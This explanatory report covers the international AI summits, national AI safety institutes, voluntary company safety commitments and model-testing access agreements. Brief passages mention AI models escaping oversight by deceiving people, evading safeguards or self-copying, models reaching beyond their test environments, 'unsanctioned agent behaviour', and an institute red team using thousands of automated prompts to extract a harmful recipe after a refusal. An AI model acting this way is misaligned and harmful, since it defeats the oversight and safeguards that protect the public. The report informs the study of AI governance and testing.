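# National AI safety institutes and government-industry dialogue in the AI summit process

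## The AI summits and the institutes set up alongside them

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. A fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have taken part and have used the summits to make voluntary promises about safety. Over the same period, several states have founded national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate them. The institutes have tested some of these companies' models, generally with the companies' consent.

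### Frontier AI and why governments want to see it early

Most of the promises and most of the testing concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes these as highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some narrow, single-purpose AI with capabilities that could cause harm. By the Seoul summit six months later, the definition covered general-purpose "models or systems" and no longer mentioned narrow AI, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. Both definitions are relative and specify no model size, amount of computing power or date, so a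 model stops qualifying as better ones appear, and the set of companies concerned can change as well.

Governments worry about these models partly because nobody fully understands their capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. At Bletchley, the governments singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and wrote of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ministers in Seoul were more specific, naming two severe risks in the texts collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might meaningfully help a terrorist group or other non-state actor to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

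A government that waits for a model's release learns about a dangerous capability at the same time as everyone else, including anyone who wants to misuse it. Testing before release gives the developer time to add protections or withhold the model. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies or company divisions therefore backed testing before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the session's chair, records their support.

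A government cannot run such a test alone, because before release the developer controls the model and decides who may query it, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. In the chair's statement, governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place, within their local laws, but no company committed to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) notes that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the company releases it. It also cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute this access. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the first six months, but it illustrates how the institute depended on the developers' cooperation.

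### The summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). According to a UK government press release (2023) from the opening day, 28 countries and the EU backed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies, which they accepted might differ between countries. They asked developers for "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities, which leaves each company to judge what its context requires. A smaller group, which included neither China nor any Chinese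 company, issued a statement on testing. A minister told the UK Parliament that before the summit the government had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, an early version of what companies would promise in Seoul.

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, much of it by video link, and made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. China is on neither list. The text with the most bearing on company conduct was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to, including Zhipu from China, as the UK announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.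 Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will measure and limit severe risks from its models. The UK government had added more companies to its page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), by February 2025, and the total is now twenty.

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Its main statement favoured "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI and addressed digital divides and the sustainability of AI. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries signed, including France, China and India, but the UK and the United States did not. A UK spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Downing Street denied that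 it was following the Trump administration. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that pro-growth policies should take priority over safety. People concerned about safety also objected. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urged countries not to sign so vague a text, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

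The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026, and India made sharing AI's benefits its main purpose. A revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) bore the dates 18 and 19 February, but the final New Delhi Declaration came out on 21 February. That evening, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, gave the number of endorsers as 88. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, while *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives a count of 91.

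The United States and the UK, which had stayed out of the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China and Russia, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026). They probably did so partly because it requires so little. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the declaration as nonbinding and the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". One of the declaration's seven pillars concerns secure and trusted AI, and its practical proposal is a shared store of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, however, maintained in Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI* that "safety and trust are at the centre".

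Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, lists two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety was the declared subject at Bletchley, one of three goals in Seoul and one of seven pillars in New Delhi, so the stated priorities give it more prominence in Geneva than it had in New Delhi. The summit has no agreed text yet. Federal Councillor Albert Rosti said in Geneva that Switzerland wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI governance (NDTV, 2026). Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to steer the preparations.

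The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and includes a rule that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. This rule is worth having because companies may be both negotiating partners and donors. Stakeholders consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) were frustrated with summits that produce principles without implementation, and wanted Geneva to go beyond declarations. The United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

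### What a national AI safety institute is

The UK launched the first institute, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation. Its first milestone was to have a process for evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do, ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. The United States announced its own institute around the time of the summit and placed it inside NIST, the national standards agency. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Japan and Singapore also had institutes by May 2024, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

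In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders in Seoul commended AI safety institutes, which they described as public or government-backed institutions "that facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The "and/or" means a body can be an AI safety institute without ever working with an unreleased model. The description includes no power to inspect a company, license a product or impose a fine. The ministers who met the next day planned to use the institutes to share good practice and evaluation datasets and to develop guidelines on testing. The leaders also wanted to connect the institutes internationally, and a network followed in November 2024.

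An AI safety institute that finds a dangerous capability in a model can report it to the developer, inform its own government or publish the result. It can't block the model's release, as a medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market, so it relies on others to act. Its influence therefore depends a good deal on how early it sees the model and whether the company takes its findings seriously.

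### Declarations, commitments, access agreements and laws

Governments and companies often announce several agreements at the same event, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

The summit declarations are statements of intent endorsed by governments. At Bletchley, governments affirmed, resolved and encouraged. The declarations have no enforcement behind them, and companies are not parties to them. In their own declaration, the Seoul leaders only "note" the companies' promises.

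The companies' Seoul commitments are voluntary, but outsiders can check parts of them, above all the promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its protections or stop. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies write the frameworks and set the thresholds themselves, with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". If a company keeps a commitment, that is weak evidence that the commitment had any effect, because the company may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI had adopted its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the year before the Seoul summit, and Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs,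 pointed to that policy when she welcomed the commitments.

An access agreement is an arrangement between one company and one institute that lets the institute's staff test certain models. To be useful, it has to specify practical details such as which version of the model the testers get, how long before release they get it, whether the safeguards are on or off, and who may read the results. The Bletchley statement on testing, which companies and governments backed together, is similar in spirit but specifies none of these details. A company can therefore publicly endorse pre-deployment testing while still being months away from giving testers access.

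A law binds every company within its scope, including those that have signed no voluntary commitments, and public authorities can enforce it. The summits cannot legislate, and their texts leave legislation to each country's own legal framework. Some who praised the Seoul commitments expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to the developer xAI, thought the commitments helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Nine months later, in Paris, Vance warned against excessive regulation.

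As long as governments have no legal right to see a model, they depend on what companies will agree to. This raises three questions: how governments and companies meet and bargain at a summit, what the institutes do afterwards and on what authority, and whether the summits and the promises companies make there change how they act.

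## How governments and companies meet and make agreements at a summit

Governments and companies settle most of a summit's texts before it opens. At Bletchley Park, the attending countries agreed to the declaration on the first day, according to the UK government's chair's summary. The Seoul commitments also came out on the first day of that summit, with sixteen companies already named. Officials and company lawyers almost certainly wrote both texts beforehand. The process starts with the choice of a host, and the public meeting comes late in it.

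### From the choice of host to the deadline

Each host takes over from the one before. At the New Delhi summit, Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the next one, Digital Watch reported. Swiss ministries had already prepared their offer to host in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The new host then collects views on what the summit should cover. On 1 April 2026, more than fourteen months before the Geneva summit, two Swiss ambassadors, Thomas Schneider of the communications office BAKOM and Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry, helped to moderate an invite-only roundtable of officials, academics, companies, civil society groups and international organisations. The organisers wrote up the results, with comments from the wider community, in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit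 Strategy* (2026) for a meeting in Bern later that month. Companies, and the academics and campaigners who are invited, can therefore influence the agenda long before anybody drafts a declaration.

The host also decides who attends which session. At Bletchley, all the attending countries joined the declaration, but the statement on testing came from a much smaller meeting. The UK also held roundtables on both days. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, chaired one on priorities for the next five years. The public record of that day's roundtables is a set of summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which the UK government discussed with each chair and published as host, noting that they were not government policy. Such summaries list themes, so outsiders can't easily find out which company or government argued for what.

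After the meetings, the host usually writes the announcement, which can make an agreement sound firmer than it is. Participants may also make the next summit the deadline for meeting their commitments. This is an easy way to put pressure on companies, because ministers, executives and journalists will all be in one place on a known date, but it works only if somebody asks who has delivered.

### Bletchley: a request for policies and a statement on testing

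The UK made its first request of companies before the Bletchley summit, when it encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. A host can make such a request without negotiating a text or getting other governments' consent, and it gives companies a reason to have a written policy by the time their executives arrive. Companies could refuse with no consequence beyond some embarrassment.

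The second Bletchley text was the chair's statement on testing, which the UK government published on 2 November 2023. The governments involved were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK, together with the EU. The companies involved were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

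These participants divided responsibility for safety between developers and governments. Developers have to design and run safety tests, and they have the technical means to reduce the risks. Governments have to set the overall framework, including standards, and they accepted a role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Every company on the list except the French company Mistral AI was American or belonged to an American group, so this wording gave the leading role to the US government. The British institute would have to work mostly on other countries' models. The participants added that governments remain responsible for protecting their own citizens wherever a model is in use. Governments also planned to share test results with the countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.

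The governments also planned to invest in public testing capacity, lend each other staff, develop best practices and work towards shared methods and standards. Almost all of these plans have a qualification, such as "depending on their circumstances", "as appropriate" or "in due course". The companies committed to even less. They acknowledged that rigorous assessment before and after release was critical, and shared the ambition to put the session's outcomes into practice.

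The UK government's announcements were bolder than the statement. In the statement, the participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing. The UK government wrote on the web page introducing the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that they "have agreed to collaborate". It went further in its press release and described a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. This fairly described what the UK hoped for, but the statement gave no government the power to bring it about.

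The promise in the statement is too loose for anyone to break. No body checks whether the tests take place, and there is no penalty for a company that refuses access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeats a press report that three of four developers had not provided "agreed" pre-release access by April 2024. The published statement contains no such agreement, so if the four companies did agree to this, they must have done so elsewhere, and the public has no wording to judge them by.

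### Seoul: eight clauses and a date

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are far more specific. The UK government's text has a preamble, eight numbered clauses and some definitions. The companies "undertake" to follow the commitments, a stronger verb than any they used at Bletchley.

In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit, to show how they have kept the commitments. They also affirm existing good practices. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and protecting the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They also include rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and tools that let users tell whether a picture or recording comes from an AI. The companies reserve the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided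 they explain the changes publicly, so a company can later weaken its framework and still comply with the text.

The first four clauses contain the main safety procedure. Suppose a developer suspects that its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

- **Clause I, assess the risk.** The developer has to do this before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside test results, again "as appropriate".
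- **Clause II, set a threshold.** The developer decides at what point the risk would be intolerable unless it adds adequate protections. It has to explain how it chose that point, give specific examples, and monitor how close the model is to it. Trusted outsiders should have some input.
- **Clause III, plan the protections.** These might include training the model to refuse certain requests, or tighter security around unreleased weights.
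- **Clause IV, decide whether to go on.** If the model reaches the threshold, the developer may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk, after protections, would stay below the threshold. If no protections can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Clause IV is the strongest promise any company has made at a summit. It applies to development as well as release, so it could require a company to abandon a training run that has cost a lot of money. Its weak point is the word "assess", because the developer designs the tests, sets the threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. If it runs poor tests or overestimates its safeguards, it can release a dangerous model and still believe it has kept clause IV.

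In the remaining clauses, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments, taking account of emerging standards (clause V), and to assign internal roles and sufficient resources (clause VI). They also promise to report publicly on how they implement the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (clause VII). Each company weighs that balance for itself. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government, defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI would therefore share them with the US government, and the Chinese developer Zhipu with China's. No government can be sure of receiving the details from every company and being able to compare them.

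Under clause VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in checking their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company can satisfy the clause by saying that it involves no outside parties.

The text is much clearer about when a model breaches a threshold than about when a company breaches the commitments. Thresholds may be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A framework too vague to apply would fail this requirement. But the companies and governments appointed nobody to rule on the frameworks, and they agreed on no penalty for a company that publishes its framework late, publishes one with no substance or ignores the one it published.

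Critics immediately objected that the commitments were voluntary. One complained in Computer Weekly that there was no international agreement on "red lines" for unacceptably dangerous development. When the magazine asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The law firm Freshfields was more favourable, noting that governments have long used voluntary promises for new technologies, including a set that the White House obtained from large technology companies in 2023. It found it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had taken part. China's government is missing from both lists of states at Seoul, and a binding agreement between companies would probably have had fewer signatories.

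### Paris: the date falls due

At the Paris summit, companies were due to deliver the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Ministers had also said in Seoul that they would aim to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds by then, Freshfields reported. Shared thresholds would have given outsiders a standard for judging the companies' own thresholds.

A deadline tied to the next summit is weaker because a different government is in charge when it falls due. The UK and South Korea obtained the companies' promise, but it fell due at a summit hosted by France. The Seoul text did not require France to collect the frameworks, read them or name companies that had none. France had its own priorities, and the main Paris statement was for countries rather than companies to sign. Anyone could check whether a company had delivered by looking for its framework, and several researchers later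 did.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two new commitments that India had obtained from companies, officially named the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. He called them "a shared commitment for inclusive and shared AI", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit*. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by the consultancy DGA Group.

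In one commitment, companies agreed to analyse their usage data and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, according to Fortune, so that governments and researchers can study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Indian ministry hoped that this would help governments to "craft informed strategies", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Economists can survey workers about AI, but only its developers can see what millions of them type into it, so the promise could be useful even though it is modest.

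The other commitment is to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and cultural settings. This is partly about quality, because a model that works well in English may work badly in Tamil. It may also matter for safety, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in one language can miss it in another. DGA Group read the commitment as extending safety testing to multilingual capabilities. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called it the first clear, if nonbinding, requirement of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy. If they are right, people outside government and the large companies can get their concerns into a summit text, given enough time.

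The New Delhi commitments differ from Seoul's mainly in how much they could require of a company. Keeping the Seoul promises might one day force a developer to shelve a model, while the New Delhi promises require it to publish some statistics and run more tests, with no threshold or halt. Companies also keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", in the words of Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. This makes it easier for very different companies to sign, but two of them could publish figures that nobody can compare and both say they had complied. A breach is also hard to define, since almost any additional testing in another language "strengthens" evaluation to some extent.

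DGA Group's view that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi seems more accurate than Fortune's description of the two promises as safety commitments. The companies' promises had changed with the hosts' agendas, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) traced from existential risks at Bletchley to real-world impact in New Delhi. The Seoul commitments remained on paper, and the New Delhi commitments did not replace them or provide the monitor they had lacked.

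### Company influence and sponsors' money

An obvious objection is that companies help write the rules by which the public will judge them. They attend the preparatory meetings, sit with ministers and approve the wording of their own commitments. They may also pay for part of the event. A host that wants famous chief executives and investment announcements at its summit has reason not to press for anything those executives would refuse to sign.

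The texts give this objection some support. Seoul's exception for commercial information, the "if at all" in clause VIII and New Delhi's free choice of methods all suit companies. But they don't prove undue influence. Governments could not compel anyone to sign, so they would have had to offer easy terms even if no company had paid for any part of the summit. Clause IV is also evidence against undue influence, because a text written purely for the companies' convenience probably would not have included a promise to abandon a model.

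The reply to the objection is that governments need the companies. The developers know what their unreleased models can do, what safeguards they have tried and which tests are practical. Ministers who drafted a threshold without them might easily pick one that nobody could measure. This is a good reason to question companies closely and include their engineers in the discussions, but a much weaker reason to let them settle the final wording, and no reason to take their money.

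The Swiss Federal Council has set a rule that sponsors will not influence the Geneva summit's agenda or outcomes. The government had already secured funding from its existing budget in January 2026, and the main event is cheap enough that it shouldn't need to depend on any one donor. But the rule is a statement of intent, and outsiders could check whether it was followed only if they knew who had paid, how much, and what access the sponsors received.

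A rule on sponsorship does not cover everything around the official programme. The association digitalswitzerland, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy, is an official partner of the summit and plans "a major global side event" and a Swiss AI action plan, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. This is not improper, but a company that wants ministers to hear its views can reach them in Geneva in many ways without sponsoring anything. Knowing more about the models than the ministers do is probably the most effective way.

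### The White House Accord and Dumfries House

In 2026, governments and companies also made agreements outside the summit series, in smaller groups and at much shorter notice. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier AI systems, and the administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish it. Outsiders can't tell what the companies have agreed to under this framework, whereas they can read summit promises and object to the wording.

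Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both agreed to the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

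The agreement fits on one page and has four layers. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes.

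The external auditor is an advance on Seoul, where companies only had to explain whether they involved outsiders. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can presumably choose an auditor sympathetic to it, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the accord's four layers includes a threshold at which the company must stop, which was the central part of the Seoul text. The accord's subject, "super intelligence," also had no settled definition, and Trump ordered officials the same day to propose a federal one within 60 days.

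Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it unless its measures become law. He told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

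Twelve days before the accord, on 17 September, King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported that he planned to invite about 30 industry figures and keep his own views to himself. At the meeting he was fairly direct, asking, "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" (The Korea Times, *The king and AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied in his own speech that a company should hold back a product that isn't safe enough and keep working on it, which leaves the decision with the company. The other guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan and the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti. NDTV Profit's *King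 Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* reported that Buckingham Palace confirmed China was represented but gave no details. The meeting produced no commitments, Stan (2026) noted that day in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

The Dumfries House meeting produced no agreed text, but it was still useful to the British government. Politico had reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's institute until American officials had tested them. In October, Narayan listed Dumfries House among the talks through which Britain had worked to keep its access to models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was a minister reporting a success, and his account doesn't establish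 how much the King's guests contributed to it. But it shows that governments and companies can use a meeting to bargain over something specific even when they don't agree a text.

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks through the autumn, and on 4 December the King launched ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The foundation had also convened a preliminary discussion with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers before the Bletchley summit. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. Contributing to the principles is a weaker commitment than signing them would be, and the foundation states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

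Most of the ten principles are too general for anyone to break. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) summarises some of these: AI is an essential engine of human progress, prudence at the frontier is common sense, and AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a more specific passage, under which developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Another passage concerns absolute limits on biological weapons, AI that copies itself autonomously and attacks on critical systems. Those limits will require an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). In Seoul, companies had promised to set such limits themselves and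 stay within them, but by the end of 2026 several of the same companies had helped to write a text that leaves the hardest limits to governments.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep deciding alone what happens. He said the companies warn that their own products may threaten human existence, while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to raise the matter at a G20 meeting in Florida later in December. His government also wants to use its coming G20 presidency to form what The National called a regulatory "coalition of the willing".

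## National institutes: their powers, money and access to models

Between summits, governments deal with frontier developers mainly through their national institutes. Most can ask a company for an unreleased model but can't require the company to provide it. Their budgets are very unequal. In 2026, the British and American institutes both moved closer to their countries' political leaders.

### Nine institutes compared

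The EU AI Office is more a regulator than a research body, but it is included here because it can compel developers to cooperate. The entries for the seven bodies outside the UK and the United States are based on their founding arrangements. Several of these bodies get their money from a larger host, so the budgets can be compared only roughly.

| Institute | Parent body | Power to compel developers | Budget | Main task |
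|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | None | About £60 million a year from 2026–27 | Testing frontier models, researching safeguards |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | About $10 million a year | Evaluating models, writing guidance |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and access to models, backed by fines | Part of the Commission's budget | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models |
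| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Through the host agency | Guidance on evaluation and standards |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | Through the host centre | Research on testing and safe design |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the national AI law | Through the host institute | Evaluating risks, supporting policy |
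| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | Funding and conducting safety research |
| France: INESIA | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | None | Through its member bodies | Coordinating existing state evaluators and researchers |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and IT | None | Through the government's IndiaAI Mission | Coordinating research at universities and other partners |

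The UK spends far more on its institute than the United States does, although most of the leading developers are American. DSIT, the British science and technology department, gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26. The 2025 spending review set aside another £240 million for it within a £2 billion AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the plan covers the four financial years from 2026–27, so AISI can expect an average of about £60 million a year, slightly less than in 2025–26. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

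The two institutes nevertheless have similar jobs. The AI Security Institute lists its work as testing leading systems before their public release, informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and researching solutions, partly through more than £15 million in grants. The American institute is the main US government body that tests models before release, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article syndicated by Hindustan Times. Its budget is very small by the standards of a large developer.

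In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved responsibility for AISI from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The move gives the institute a shorter route to the people who could act on an alarming test result. It also puts the institute in the same office as a new AI Taskforce, whose job includes spreading AI through the public sector and using it to boost growth. The same minister may therefore receive a bad test result for a model and be responsible for getting hospitals to use it.

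The French and Indian institutes mainly coordinate researchers who already work elsewhere, and Japan's has concentrated on guidance. This kind of work needs much less access to unreleased models, so losing early access would hurt AISI far more than most of its counterparts.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern models that a company puts on the EU market, and they don't give the Office a routine right to test every model weeks before launch. The EU can therefore force a company to cooperate, but usually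 later than the stage at which AISI hopes to get voluntary access.

### How an access agreement works

A company and an institute usually start with a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do and normally can't be enforced in court. In the UK, AISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also had relationships with the US institute since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times. In May 2026 the US institute announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, but the White House had it take the announcement down.

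When a model is nearly ready, the company usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the institute's staff send the model questions and tasks. Testers can measure the most harmful things the model is capable of when its safeguards are off, and how hard it is for an outsider to get at those capabilities when they are on. An institute that gets only the finished public version may conclude that the model can't answer a question when the safeguards are blocking the answer.

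*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, describes one of AISI's tests of safeguards. Members of its red team asked a model how to make a lethal mixture at home, and the model refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

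Testing an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, requires more access than a chat window provides. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers need a record of every step. Companies may regard these records as commercially sensitive, and access agreements drafted for chatbots may not cover them.

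The testers then report their findings to the company in private, which gives it time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it. For the same reason, the New York Times agreed not to name the model that gave out the recipe. The company decides what to change and whether to postpone the launch.

Publication is the last step, and it is optional. An institute may issue a report on one model, include its results in a general survey or publish nothing. Because companies share models voluntarily, testers may worry that embarrassing a company will affect their access to its next model. AISI still published findings in 2026 on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic then didn't share the next version of Mythos with AISI. There is no public evidence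 that the findings caused this, but an institute with no right of access can't rule out that kind of reprisal.

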